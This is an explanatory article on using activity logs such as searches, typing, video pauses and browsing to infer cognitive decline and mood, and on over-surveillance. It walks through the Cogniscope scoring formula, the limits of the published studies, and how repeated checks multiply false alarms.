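# The risk of over-surveillance when online activity is used to monitor cognition and mood

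## How online activity is turned into a health score

Health inference from online activity uses software to estimate whether a person's memory is declining or their mood is low. The software analyzes records that people leave unintentionally, including the pages they open, the words they search for, how fast they type and where they pause a video. Researchers hope these records will reveal dementia or depression earlier than a visit to the doctor does. But a company, an insurer or a relative can also use them to draw conclusions about someone's health that the person has never heard and might not want to share. This creates a risk of over-surveillance, which is monitoring that goes further than its benefit to the monitored person justifies.

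### The conditions and the data

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Dementia is a decline severe enough to interfere with that independence, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. MCI often comes before dementia but does not always lead to it. Samsung (2025), citing the Alzheimer's Association, reports that 12 to 18% of people aged 60 and older live with MCI and that 10 to 15% of them progress to dementia each year. MCI can also be hard to distinguish from normal ageing. Some people feel their memory slipping yet perform normally on standard tests, and *CogniPaz, an Ecologically Oriented Gamified mHealth Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment* notes that their complaints frequently overlap with those of people with MCI.

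There is no test for low mood like those for memory, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. People rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt down, slept badly or lost interest in things, and their answers add up to a score between 0 and 27. A high score suggests depression but does not confirm it. Software trained on these scores therefore predicts how someone would score on the questionnaire, not whether they have depression.

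Doctors want to find cognitive decline early partly because antibody treatments now exist for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease (De Anda‐Duran, Hwang and colleagues, *An Abbreviated Version of the Digital Trail Making Test‐ Part B*, 2025). The usual paper-and-pencil tests can miss early changes and can't be repeated often. The US National Institute on Aging is therefore spending $16 million over five years on short smartphone tests meant to distinguish the beginnings of dementia from normal fluctuations in middle age, according to Penn State's *$16M NIH grant to develop, disseminate online tools for assessing dementia risk* (2026).

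Those smartphone tests are active testing, meaning that the person knowingly does a task in order to be measured. For example, in *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* (Stocco, 2026), 51 older adults, 24 of them with a form of MCI that mainly affects memory, took an eight-minute online memory test every week for up to a year. The resulting score detected MCI with up to 87% accuracy.

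Passive monitoring collects data from what a person does anyway, without asking them to take a test or answer questions. It uses the activity log, a time-stamped record of online actions such as pages opened, searches, pauses, skips, clicks and keystroke timing. A single entry means little, so the software looks for patterns over weeks or months, often by comparing a person with their own earlier behaviour. The result is an inferred health state, a conclusion about someone's health that software draws from data the person did not give as health information. Passive monitoring takes less effort than a weekly test, but it also removes the moment when the person would notice that someone was measuring them.

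Researchers differ on what counts as active or passive monitoring. The systematic review *Diagnostic digital phenotyping in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* classes prompts, cognitive tasks and self-reported symptoms as active, and location tracking and screen use as passive. *Digital health data-driven approaches to understand human behavior* counts social media data and online searches as data that individuals actively generate. People do type their own searches, but someone looking up a recipe is not taking a memory test, so software that scores the search for signs of decline is monitoring that person passively.

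The wider field is called digital phenotyping, the measurement of a person's behaviour or health from data produced by their own devices. In biology, a phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits. *Issues and opportunities of digital phenotyping* traces the term to psychiatry, where researchers proposed it as a way to gather data on the signs of schizophrenia in people's behaviour and social life. Researchers also apply this approach to mood. Disrupted sleep can be a sign of depression, and *Exploring the digital footprint of depression* describes how researchers look for comparable signs in how often and how intensely someone uses the internet. The related term "digital biomarker" usually refers to more direct bodily measurements, such as variability in walking speed, though Andreoletti, Haller and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Mapping the ethical landscape of digital biomarkers*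 that the two overlap considerably.

### Three settings for the same data

Much depends on who collects the log and why. In a research study with informed consent, participants learn what the researchers will collect and agree to it for a set period. Samsung (2026) describes one such study, which it runs with the Neuroscape centre at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers aim to enrol 200 adults from each decade of age between 40 and 89. Participants wear a watch that records heart rate, sleep and activity for a year, and complete cognitive assessments at three points. These assessments matter scientifically as well as ethically because the researchers can check the passive data against them.

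When monitoring is a product feature, the user switches it on and expects a personal benefit, the company that makes the product runs it, and there is usually no end date. Samsung announced such a feature in January 2026. According to Android Authority's *Samsung says Galaxy wearables will soon help detect early signs of dementia* (2026), the company will use its watches and rings to check for slurred speech, slower movement or changes in how people use other devices in the home. Samsung says the feature is meant to warn users and their families so that they can seek medical help sooner, and that it will not diagnose anyone.

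A platform or an advertiser may also infer a person's health for its own purposes, without anyone asking it to, and that person may never find out. Andreoletti and colleagues list targeted advertising, product development and sale to third parties among the commercial uses of such data. They warn that users may not know how companies use the data or may have too little control over where it goes.

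Real products sometimes cross between these settings. In July 2026, *Want Samsung Health cloud sync?* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that users of Samsung's health app who refused to let the company use their data for AI training might lose their health data in the cloud. The same day, *Samsung clarifies what happens to your data if you withdraw Samsung Health* (Mishra, 2026) reported Samsung's reply that the data it collects for AI training is separate from the data it uses to provide the service. Even if the data is separate, people who had turned on a health feature for their own benefit were being asked to let the company use their data to develop its AI.

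### From a paused video to a flag

Cogniscope, a project at Pennsylvania State University, shows how a log becomes a score, because its developers have published both the formula and the database design. *Cogniscope* (Drishti and Farooque, 2025) presented a simulation of social media users whose cognition declines. A successor with the same short title (Farooque, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) revised the simulation in May 2026 and added a working browser extension for YouTube.

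The extension starts recording when a video plays. It logs the time of each pause, rewind and jump to another point, along with the video's title and length and the type of device. The database also has fields for how long the viewer was idle before an action and for their mood before and after the session. At intervals, a multiple-choice question written by a language model from the video's transcript appears over the video. The extension records the viewer's answer, whether it is correct and how many seconds it took.

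Cogniscope combines passive data on pauses and rewinds with small active tests, which are questions shown during an evening's viewing. It has two tracks. The one for older adults focuses on delayed recall, response times and replays. The one for young people's mental health covers when they watch, the emotional tone of the content and the consistency of their mood reports.

For cognition, the software reduces a session to one number, which Farooque and colleagues call behavioural coherence:

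C = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × e^(−t/60) + 0.2 × (1 − skip rate) + 0.2 × consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions that the viewer answers correctly, t is the response time in seconds, and consistency is how steady the responses are. The exponential term equals 1 for an instant answer and shrinks towards 0 as the viewer takes longer. Each component and the total score lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In the simulation experiments, a score below 0.65 counts as a sign that the user has entered the MCI state.

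Suppose a viewer gets half the questions right, takes 12 seconds over each, has a skip rate of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.7.

| Component | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| Response time, e^(−12/60) | 0.819 | 0.2 | 0.164 |
| 1 − skip rate | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.140 |
| Consistency | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.140 |
| Score | | | 0.644 |

The score is about 0.64, just under the threshold, so the software raises a flag. Early cognitive decline could produce these numbers, but so could boredom with the video, cooking while watching, or a phone ringing during two of the questions, and the formula doesn't account for any of these possibilities.

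The score was also only just low enough to be flagged. If the same viewer had answered in 6 seconds instead of 12, the score would have been 0.66 and the system would not have flagged it. With ten questions in a session, one more correct answer would have raised the original score to 0.68. The developers present the project as passive monitoring, but 80% of the score's weight comes from how people respond to the pop-up questions. Only the skip rate comes from their viewing behavior.

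### What the simulations can establish

All of Cogniscope's published results come from simulated users. For the main dataset, the researchers created 200 simulated users who each watch five short videos a day for 200 days, producing 200,000 records. The program first assigns each user a state for the day: healthy, mild cognitive impairment or one of three stages of Alzheimer's disease. It then draws the user's accuracy, response time, skipping and consistency from distributions that the researchers set for that state. A classifier that infers the state from this behaviour is therefore recovering the researchers' own settings.

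In the simulation, healthy users are set to react in 4 to 6 seconds, users with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) in 7 to 10, and users with early Alzheimer's disease in 11 to 14. These ranges do not overlap, so in clean data reaction time alone is enough to tell the groups apart. The full model reached 100% accuracy, which Farooque and colleagues call a "simulator sanity check" and say nobody should read as evidence of clinical value. They consider a harder test more informative, in which the model uses only the coherence score. In that test, it reached 89% accuracy and an F1 of 0.82 for MCI. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the software finds, and a perfect score is 1.

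The detector flags users who score below 0.65. Simulated users score 0.88 on average when healthy, 0.69 with MCI and 0.49 with early Alzheimer's disease. The average user with MCI therefore should not be flagged, yet the detector catches over 95% of simulated users within ten days of the onset of MCI. This is probably because the researchers measure the time to the first positive detection, so one bad day is enough. That does little harm in the simulation, where healthy users stay near 0.88, but healthy people in real life could be flagged because they have bad days for many reasons.

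The results also vary widely with the design of the simulation. When Drishti and Farooque gave their classifier viewing behaviour alone, it achieved an F1 of 0.12 for MCI. Five months later, the equivalent figure was 1.00. Both datasets were simulated, so the difference does not reflect a change in real people's behaviour. The earlier work identified every simulated case of MCI within 50 days, but only 43% of its flags were correct.

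Another dataset contains 504 simulated sessions of about ten questions each, imitating what the extension would record in use. Fixed rules sort the sessions into nine categories, such as "fast but inaccurate" and "delayed recall weakness", which describe learning styles and are not diagnoses. The rules achieved a macro F1 of 0.47, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the nine categories. They did worst on "slow but accurate" sessions, recognising only about 2% of them, probably because the rules run in a fixed order and the "stable learner" rule, which ignores speed, comes first. This is a problem for a tool with a track for older adults, because many healthy older people are slow but accurate.

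To find out whether the score works on people, researchers would have to record what real volunteers watch, have clinicians assess the same volunteers independently, and compare the two. Stocco's weekly memory test went through a small comparison of this kind, but Cogniscope has not. Unlike real people, its simulated users go through several years' worth of decline in 200 days, never recover, and do not vary by age, language or culture. Farooque and colleagues offer the software as a test bed for other researchers' models and state that they do not claim to detect any condition in real users. Good results in the simulation do not show whether the method works on people.

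The extension is nevertheless open to the public. Its Chrome Web Store page, *Cogni-Scope*, lists it under education and recommends it to students, researchers and anyone who wants to improve their focus. The page describes tracking "cognitive performance and memory retention" but doesn't mention MCI or dementia. It showed five users for the April 2026 version. The developer declares there that the extension handles personally identifiable information, user activity and website content. Drishti and Farooque had also imagined a version without an extension, in which a platform inserts the quizzes among its recommended videos. The same design could therefore be used in research, as a study aid that people install themselves, or by a platform to test its users as they scroll.

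### What counts as over-surveillance

Farooque and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of ethics that passive monitoring "carries over-surveillance risks". They name three safeguards: only authorised reviewers can see a prediction; messages to users describe changes in their behaviour in neutral words and never mention a disease or a risk score; and a human reviews any clinical interpretation. They do not define over-surveillance, so nobody can tell whether these safeguards prevent it.

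Over-surveillance is monitoring that is wider, longer, more revealing or open to more people than its benefit to the monitored person justifies. Cogniscope's monitoring would be too wide if it logged every video when a few sessions a month would be enough, and too long if it kept recording after a doctor had already answered the question. It would reveal too much if video titles exposed a bereavement or a political interest that has no bearing on memory. It would be open to too many people if a relative or an advertiser could see the score.

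In the definition, "benefit" means benefit to the person whose activity is logged. Gains to a company do not count, and neither do gains to science, which is why a research study has to ask participants to consent to monitoring that may never help them. The same recording can therefore be proportionate in one setting and excessive in another, and an unproven score justifies very little monitoring outside a study designed to test it.

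By this definition, Cogniscope's three safeguards are only partial. Restricted access limits how many people see a prediction, while neutral wording and human review limit the harm a mistaken prediction can do. All three take effect after the extension has recorded the data, so none of them limits what it records or for how long.

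## Checking what activity logs reveal about cognition and mood

Unlike Cogniscope's developers, other research groups have compared real volunteers' activity logs with cognitive tests or mood questionnaires. Most found a connection, but their studies are small, and few tested whether the logs can be used to detect that a particular person is getting worse, which a monitoring product would have to do.

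### Three different claims about accuracy

Two groups can differ on average and still overlap so much that the difference reveals almost nothing about an individual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy older adults type 30 words a minute on average and people with MCI type 27, with speeds in each group normally distributed and a standard deviation of 8. A study with a thousand people in each group would clearly detect the difference. Yet software that flagged everyone who typed below 28.5 words a minute would classify only about 57% of the participants correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

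Researchers therefore have to show separately that the software can classify individuals, by testing it on people whose data they did not use to build it. They also have to show separately that it can detect change, which takes repeated measurements of the same person and evidence that the log shifts when their health does and stays steady when it doesn't. For example, someone whose typing has slowed from 45 to 35 words a minute may be ill and still type faster than most of their neighbours, including one who has always typed 22 and may be well.

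Altuna's 2026 review of digital methods for finding cognitive impairment, *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, warns that a measure may distinguish groups at one point in time and still be unsuitable for monitoring people or interpreting one person's result. Companies and researchers often conflate these three uses.

### Searches, mouse movements and typing as signs of cognition

*Internet Searches and Their Relationship to Cognitive Function in Older Adults* (Austin, 2017) tested whether people with better cognition use more varied words when they search. The volunteers came from two existing studies of older adults living alone, and 76 of them let the researchers install software that recorded everything they did on their home computers. The analysis covers the 42 who used a major search engine within three months of their cognitive assessment. Their average age was 81. Austin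 compared their 2,915 searches with their combined scores on tests in five areas, including memory, attention and visual perception.

People who used more unique terms per search had higher cognitive scores. After accounting for age, sex and education, each additional unique term was associated with a score 0.39 points higher. Participants' scores ranged only from −1.15 to 1.2. Rarer words were also associated with higher scores, but longer words were not. The model that included the number of terms explained 46% of the variation in scores. The model that used word length instead explained 25%, nearly all of it probably due to age, sex and education. The number of terms therefore added roughly 20 percentage points, which is a lot for such a simple measure, though more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

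Only one of the 42 participants in Austin's study showed signs of MCI, so the study found a difference among largely healthy people and could not test whether searches identify people with an impairment. It also compared each person's searches with a single assessment, so the results do not show that anyone's searches changed as their cognition declined. Half of the participants made 22 searches or fewer in six months, so software would have very little to score. Those who made no usable search were almost eight years older on average than those who did, so a system that relied on searches would have missed many of the oldest people.

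The lowest average on this measure was 0.5 unique terms per search, which is possible only if each word counts only once, no matter how often the person repeats it. Someone who types "email" every morning to reach their inbox would then score poorly even if their memory were good. Austin also could not tell which words participants had typed and which the search engine had suggested.

Other early researchers studied how people operate a computer. Seelye and colleagues, in *Computer mouse movement patterns* (2015), recorded older adults using their computers normally for a week. Those with MCI moved the mouse less than those without it, and their movements were more variable and less efficient, with longer pauses. The difference was between small groups, and a sore wrist or an unfamiliar mouse could produce much the same pattern. Austin cites other studies that linked cognitive decline to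 the total time people spend at the computer and how much that time varies.

White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz worked on a far larger scale in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (2018). They trained software on the logs of more than 31 million search engine users and reported promising results for Parkinson's disease and preliminary ones for Alzheimer's. But no doctor examined these users. The researchers inferred who was ill from what people typed, so the software may partly have learned to recognise people who already knew or suspected that they had the disease, whereas early detection is meant to find people who don't know yet.

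More recent work has moved from home computers to phones. PsyPost's *Typing patterns on smartphones offer clues to cognitive health new research suggests* describes a study comparing phone typing with the Trail Making Test Part B, in which people connect alternating numbers and letters as fast as they can. Slower typists took longer on the test, whether or not they had a mood disorder, and the connection grew stronger as depressive symptoms increased. This supports the idea that typing reflects mental flexibility, but it also means nobody can interpret slow typing as a sign of dementia without knowing about the person's mood.

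Depp, Holden and Granholm (2025), in *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)*, reviewed attempts to infer mood, agitation and similar experiences from phones, wearables and home sensors. Most of the research was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and few studies had been replicated. Researchers usually check sensor data against people's own reports, which dementia makes less reliable. Altuna, writing in July 2026, sees digital signals as a way to decide who needs a proper assessment. She says they should be used alongside ordinary tests, reports from relatives and biological markers, and never on their own to establish the cause of someone's symptoms.

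### Search histories and phone keyboards as signs of mood

Mood researchers have gone further in classifying individuals. They can quickly compare activity logs with questionnaire answers, and Google lets people download their own search and YouTube histories, which often go back years. A University of Rochester group used such histories in two studies of students in 2020.

Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Individual-level Anxiety Detection and Prediction from Longitudinal YouTube and Google Search Engagement*, recruited 104 students. Each answered the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire with scores from 0 to 21, and the researchers classed the 60 who scored above 9 as anxious. The software then summarised each student's online activity in 16 numbers. These covered how varied the topics and hours were, when the student took long breaks (mostly for sleep) and how far the activity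 came in bursts. For the bursts, the researchers used a formula called a Hawkes process:

λ(t) = γ + Σ αβ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of new searches or videos at time t, and γ is the person's background rate. The sum runs over the person's earlier actions. Each one, at time tᵢ, raises the rate for a while, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. Each action triggers an average of α further actions, so if α is 0.5, every two videos lead to about one more. Two students who watch the same number of videos can have different values of α if one spreads them over the week and the other watches them in long sittings.

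The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.83, while a simpler statistical method reached 0.69. *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History* (Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues, 2020) then applied a related method to depression in 212 students at one college. The software grouped searches and videos into ten topics by meaning and measured how activity in one topic triggered activity in another. The researchers labelled the 99 students who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed and everyone else, including anyone who scored 14, as healthy. The software achieved an F1 of 0.77 and an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen depressed student above a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing would give 0.5.

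These results are well above chance, but the software would probably do worse in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried 600 combinations of settings and reported the best one. They used the same rounds of testing to choose it and to measure it, so part of its success is probably luck. The published figures also don't fit together well. Software that finds 82% of the 99 depressed students and correctly clears 79% of the other 113 would flag about 105 students. About 81 of those flags, or 77%, would be correct, whereas the paper reports 88%.

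In both studies, about half of the participants had the condition the software was meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.1% of US adults have a major depressive episode in a given year. If the same software were used on the general population, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

Kelly and Sharot collected volunteers' browsing histories and measured how negative the words on the pages were (*Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, 2025). People with more symptoms of poor mental health tended to read more negative pages. In an experiment, reading negative pages also lowered people's mood. A browsing history may therefore contain a cause of low mood as well as a sign of it, and software that only reads the log can't easily separate the two.

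The newest studies use what people type. Research software can replace a phone's keyboard or record from it. In *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood*, the software captured everything participants typed in any app, including web searches, but not messages from other people. To find signs of suicide risk in such text, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) built a word list for teenagers and tested it on 121,515 labelled entries. In *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents*, they report that it found more of the relevant entries, with fewer mistaken flags, than lists not designed for young people.

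Word lists can misread phrases such as "I'm dead", which teenagers usually use to mean that something is funny. Large language models can take the surrounding words into account. In September 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reported that such models had predicted from teenagers' smartphone data when depressed moods would emerge within days. Isaac Treves, who led the study, and his colleagues are developing an app that would respond to a prediction by nudging the teenager towards more positive patterns of thought. A warning a few days ahead could be more useful than telling a teenager about a mood they already know they are in. But the app can send help at the right moment only if the models anticipate a drop from a teenager's own usual mood, rather than mainly picking out teenagers who are often low.

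*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could use phone data, such as movement, screen use and sleep, to predict whether 50 cancer survivors wanted to change how they were feeling. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for people who did and did not want to change their mood, was 65% without the person's current diary entry and 74% with it. Guessing would give 50%.

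### Detecting a change in one person

A product that monitors someone for months has to compare their behaviour with what is usual for them. *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones* shows why the signs useful for this can differ from those that distinguish one person from another. The researchers analysed 22,152 messages that 30 adolescents aged 11 to 15 sent over a month. A summary from the Association of American Universities reports that the participants, all girls, used words such as "I" and "me" more on days when their mood was lower than usual. Girls whose moods were lower than their peers' also focused more on the present and the future. Software trained to distinguish low-mood girls from their peers might therefore rely on the wrong words to detect changes in one girl's mood.

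The Rochester group measured changes over a longer period in *The Relationship between Deteriorating Mental Health Conditions and Longitudinal Behavioral Changes* (Zaman, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They assessed 49 students in January 2020 and again in May, after the pandemic had closed the campus. Depression scores rose by at least five points for 20 of them. The researchers compared each student's online behaviour before and after mid-March, and checked the same weeks of 2019 to see whether such shifts happened every spring.

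Students whose depression had worsened differed from the others on all five measures of behavioural change, including late-night activity and time away from the internet. Group membership accounted for 13 to 32% of the variation, depending on the measure, so the groups must have overlapped considerably. The researchers did not test whether software could identify the individual students who were getting worse. The study also took place during a lockdown, which disrupted everyone's routine at once, so the same changes might mean something different at other times. The measures that separated the groups included pornography use and words about personal affairs, so more accurate monitoring may also have to be more intrusive.

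The earlier anxiety study came closer to forecasting change in individuals. Five months after the first round, 72 of the 104 students answered the questionnaire again, and the software predicted their new scores from their old scores and online activity. Its mean squared error was 1.87, or a typical error of about 1.4 points on the 21-point scale.

A useful comparison for that figure is the error from assuming that nobody's anxiety had changed. The paper doesn't report that error, but its other numbers give a minimum. Of the 72 students, 54 had a different score the second time, and nine of those had moved by at least five points, so the mean squared error would have been at least 3.75. The online activity therefore seems to have improved the predictions. But it is hard to explain why the error stayed at 1.86 when Zaman and colleagues repeated the test with the nine largest changes kept out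 of the training data. The model had learned from at most 63 students, none of whose scores had moved that far, and still predicted large changes as accurately as small ones. Other researchers would need to reproduce this with new students before anyone relied on it.

Evidence also comes from people with bipolar disorder, whose moods change more sharply. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a systematic review, includes 15 studies of phone use. In a series of studies lasting a year, outgoing calls, the number of people called, screen time and phone inactivity all changed in the one to two weeks before a depressive episode. Fewer measures predicted mania, and the effects were inconsistent across measures and periods. These participants already had a diagnosis, so their doctors knew which condition to watch for, but a product that monitors the general public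 doesn't have that information.

Software can also appear to track someone's mood when it has only recognised the person. If one participant is usually cheerful and another usually low, a model that can tell their phones apart will predict most days correctly without detecting any change. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* acknowledges that its models used participants' identity to capture differences between people. The researchers in the anxiety study reduced this problem by never training the software on one round of a student's data and testing it on the other. When they dropped this precaution, the results improved by one or two percent.

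### Other explanations for a change in the log

A real change in someone's behaviour may not reflect a change in their health, because ordinary events can alter an activity log in ways that resemble cognitive decline or low mood.

| Event | What the log may show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new phone or keyboard | Slower typing and more corrections | Start a new baseline for each device |
| Worsening eyesight | Long pauses and clicks on the wrong link | Ask about glasses and text size |
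| Arthritis | Slow typing and less use of the mouse | See whether the choice of words has changed too |
| New medication | Slower answers and different sleeping hours | Compare the dates |
| Bereavement | Activity at night, then days of silence | Ask the person |
| A holiday | Gaps, unfamiliar topics and shifted hours | Wait until the person is home |
| A redesigned website | Hesitation and backtracking | See whether other users changed on the same day |

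*Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* reports that typing patterns can reveal problems with fine motor control, depressive symptoms and cognitive impairment. Slow typing could therefore reflect painful fingers, low mood or a failing memory. Altuna adds that differences between devices, sensors or software versions can look like differences in cognition, and Depp and colleagues note that age-related thinning of the skin can distort a wearable sensor's readings.

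A redesigned website is the easiest event to rule out, because it affects many users at once and the company knows the date. Most of the other events leave no clear trace in the log, so the simplest way to identify them is to ask the person, which takes one question. A company could try to identify them automatically by also collecting prescriptions, locations and family news, but then it would be monitoring far more of the person's life to interpret a pause in a video.

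Depression is common, treatable and easy to mistake for cognitive decline. People with depression may give up activities they used to enjoy, lose concentration and respond slowly, which would lower a score like Cogniscope's. Altuna warns that mood symptoms can come before cognitive impairment, accompany it, mimic it or make it worse. The apathy of early dementia can also look like low mood. Software that labels depression "possible memory decline" could frighten someone with the prospect of an incurable disease and leave their depression untreated.

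### Why a model can fail on another population

Software that infers mood from activity logs relies on correlations found among the people whose data it was trained on. Late-night viewing may go with low mood among students who have morning lectures, while a nurse who works nights may watch the same videos at the same hour because she has a day off. Software trained on the students' data cannot distinguish her case from theirs.

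The available studies cover narrow groups of people, which seriously limits what they can show about anyone else. The students in the anxiety study were 21 on average, while the older adults whose searches Austin analysed averaged 81 and were mostly white, well educated and relatively healthy. The participants in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* were all college students with iPhones, and the researchers could not say whether their results would hold for clinical depression. A company that wanted to monitor the mood of 70-year-old customers with little education would find almost no relevant evidence in these studies.

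Algorithms that detect depression or infer mood have often performed poorly on data unlike the data they were trained on. Wang and colleagues describe GLOBEM, a project that evaluated 18 algorithms on four sets of phone and sensor data. Algorithms trained on some of the data and tested on another set often detected depression barely better than chance. A separate study found that software inferred mood poorly across countries, but did much better after it was adapted to a particular country. Combining several datasets helped only sometimes.

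The platform matters as well as the population, because people write differently to different audiences. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* describes one study in which people with more depressive symptoms used words such as "I" and "me" more often in their text messages, but only when writing to people close to them. In another study it describes, text messages were more useful than Twitter posts for detecting depression. A model trained on people's private messages could therefore misjudge their public posts.

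Larger studies will help researchers estimate effects more precisely and look for differences between subgroups. *Technology Effects and Child Health*, a plan for a study of 1,000 people, proposes to collect device data for three months and test whether particular search terms predict changes in mood or anxiety. But even a study of that size can't show how software will perform on kinds of people it did not include.

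Another approach is to adapt the model to each user so that it detects departures from that person's routine. This accounts for the nurse's night shifts, and Wang and colleagues report that personalised models can perform substantially better. But the software must record someone for weeks before it can assess them, and it must keep the record for comparison. If the person's memory was already failing when monitoring began, the software will treat the early decline as normal.

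### What to ask for before accepting an accuracy figure

A claim such as "90% accurate at detecting decline" means little unless the developer specifies the type of decline, the people tested and the comparison used. Altuna recommends that developers specify the condition, the intended users, the setting, the threshold for a flag and what should happen after one. A reviewer can then tell whether the evidence has to support a claim about groups, individuals or change. A developer who says a feature can detect worsening memory needs evidence from people whose memory got worse while researchers were recording them.

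The strength of a study also depends on how the researchers decided who had the condition. For MCI, clinicians should have assessed each participant without seeing the software's result. For mood, a questionnaire may be enough if the developer claims only to predict questionnaire scores. Labels inferred from people's own searches are much weaker evidence.

The software should be tested on people whose data were not used to develop it, and the developers should fix all its settings beforehand. It is worth asking how many versions they tried. With a few dozen participants the margin of error will be wide, and developers should state it. They should also report how many people the software could produce no result for. Austin monitored 76 volunteers and could analyse 42, so a product with the same limits would produce no result for 45% of the people whose computers it recorded.

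Reviewers should insist that studies compare activity logs with a simpler measure. For cognition, this could be the person's age or a short memory test. For mood, it could be their last questionnaire score or a single question about how they feel. If a two-minute questionnaire works as well, months of passive monitoring are hard to justify. Studies often omit this comparison, though it is usually easy to make because researchers have already collected the data.

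The developer of software that claims to detect change should report both its accuracy among people who are ill and how often the score falls in healthy people over the same number of months, including months with a holiday, a new phone or a bout of flu. The developer should also report results separately by age, education, language, eyesight and type of device, and repeat the test after any major update to the software or to the website it records. Researchers with no stake in the product should have reproduced the result in the setting where people will use it. Good results among students, or among patients at a memory clinic, are a reason to test the software on its intended users, but they can't replace that test.

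## Counting false alarms and weighing the benefit

Even well-tested software will flag some healthy people and miss some who are ill. The number of false alarms depends on the software's accuracy, how common the condition is among the people it monitors, and how often it checks them.

### From an accuracy figure to a number of people

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Software with 90% specificity therefore raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who has been flagged needs a different figure to know how likely they are to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition.

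Suppose software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 people, 7% of whom have dementia. It flags 560 of the 700 people with dementia and misses 140. It also flags 930 of the 9,300 people without dementia. Only 560 of the 1,490 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 38%. With the same software, this value would be much lower where the condition is rarer and much higher in a study where half the participants are ill.

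| Share of people with the condition | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 7% | 560 | 930 | 140 | 38% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7% |

About 7% of people over 65 in the United Kingdom have dementia. In *Ethical issues when using digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence*, Ford, Milne and Curlewis (2023) used that figure to assess a test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and found that 58% of the people it flagged would not have dementia.

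Improving specificity raises the positive predictive value far more than improving sensitivity does. At 7% prevalence, finding every case would raise it only from 38% to 43%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 86%. Developers can usually increase specificity by setting a stricter threshold, but the software then misses more people who are ill.

A flag with a 38% chance of being right is useful for deciding whom to assess, since the person's risk was 7% before the flag, but it is a poor basis for telling someone they have dementia.

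### What repeated checks add

A clinic might test someone's memory once a year, whereas passive monitoring can repeat the check every month or every day. If a healthy person has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the errors are independent, their chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With monthly checks, that comes to about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and 45% in five years. With daily checks, the chance reaches 97% within a year. This is a serious problem for a design like Cogniscope's, in which one bad day is enough to raise a flag.

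In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the cause of a false alarm often persists. Someone whose arthritis slows their typing in March will probably still type slowly in April. In the extreme case, the software flags the same 1% of healthy people every month, so each of them has 60 false alarms in five years. The expected total is the same as with independent errors, but far fewer people are ever flagged.

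A less extreme example, with invented numbers, is probably closer to real life. Suppose 10% of healthy users have a lasting trait, such as arthritis, that gives them a 9.1% chance of a false alarm each month, while everyone else's chance is 0.1%. The average is still 1%. Over five years, about 15% of healthy users have at least one false alarm, compared with 45% if everyone's monthly chance were 1%. But nearly everyone with the trait has at least one, and their average is more than five. A developer could truthfully report that most healthy users had never had a false alarm, even though the product had repeatedly frightened people with arthritis.

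Correlated errors also make waiting for two flags in a row less useful. If errors were independent, a healthy person would have a 0.01% chance of being flagged in both of two given months. In the example with the lasting trait, the average chance is about 0.08%, eight times as high. A phone call or a short memory test would be a better second check, because its mistakes have different causes. A redesigned website could also leave clinics with thousands of alarms to handle in the same week.

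The first check can find everyone who already has the condition, but later checks are mostly for detecting new cases, which are rarer. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people develop the condition in a year and the software detects all 100 of them. If it checks everyone monthly, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would also flag about 1,125 healthy people. Only about 8% of the people it flagged would be ill.

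### The case for detecting decline early

These false alarms might be worth accepting, because many people have dementia without knowing it. In *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems*, Dublin, Barnes and Ling (2024) report that 6.7 million older Americans have dementia and only about half have a diagnosis. Ford and colleagues cite a review that estimated that 62% of dementia cases worldwide are undetected. They also describe a British study in which people were diagnosed an average of 3.5 years after meeting the criteria for dementia.

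In the same British study, people with dementia who lived with a partner were twice as likely to have a diagnosis as those in other settings. People who live alone may therefore benefit most from passive monitoring, because their computer may record changes, such as starting to pay bills twice, that nobody else is there to notice.

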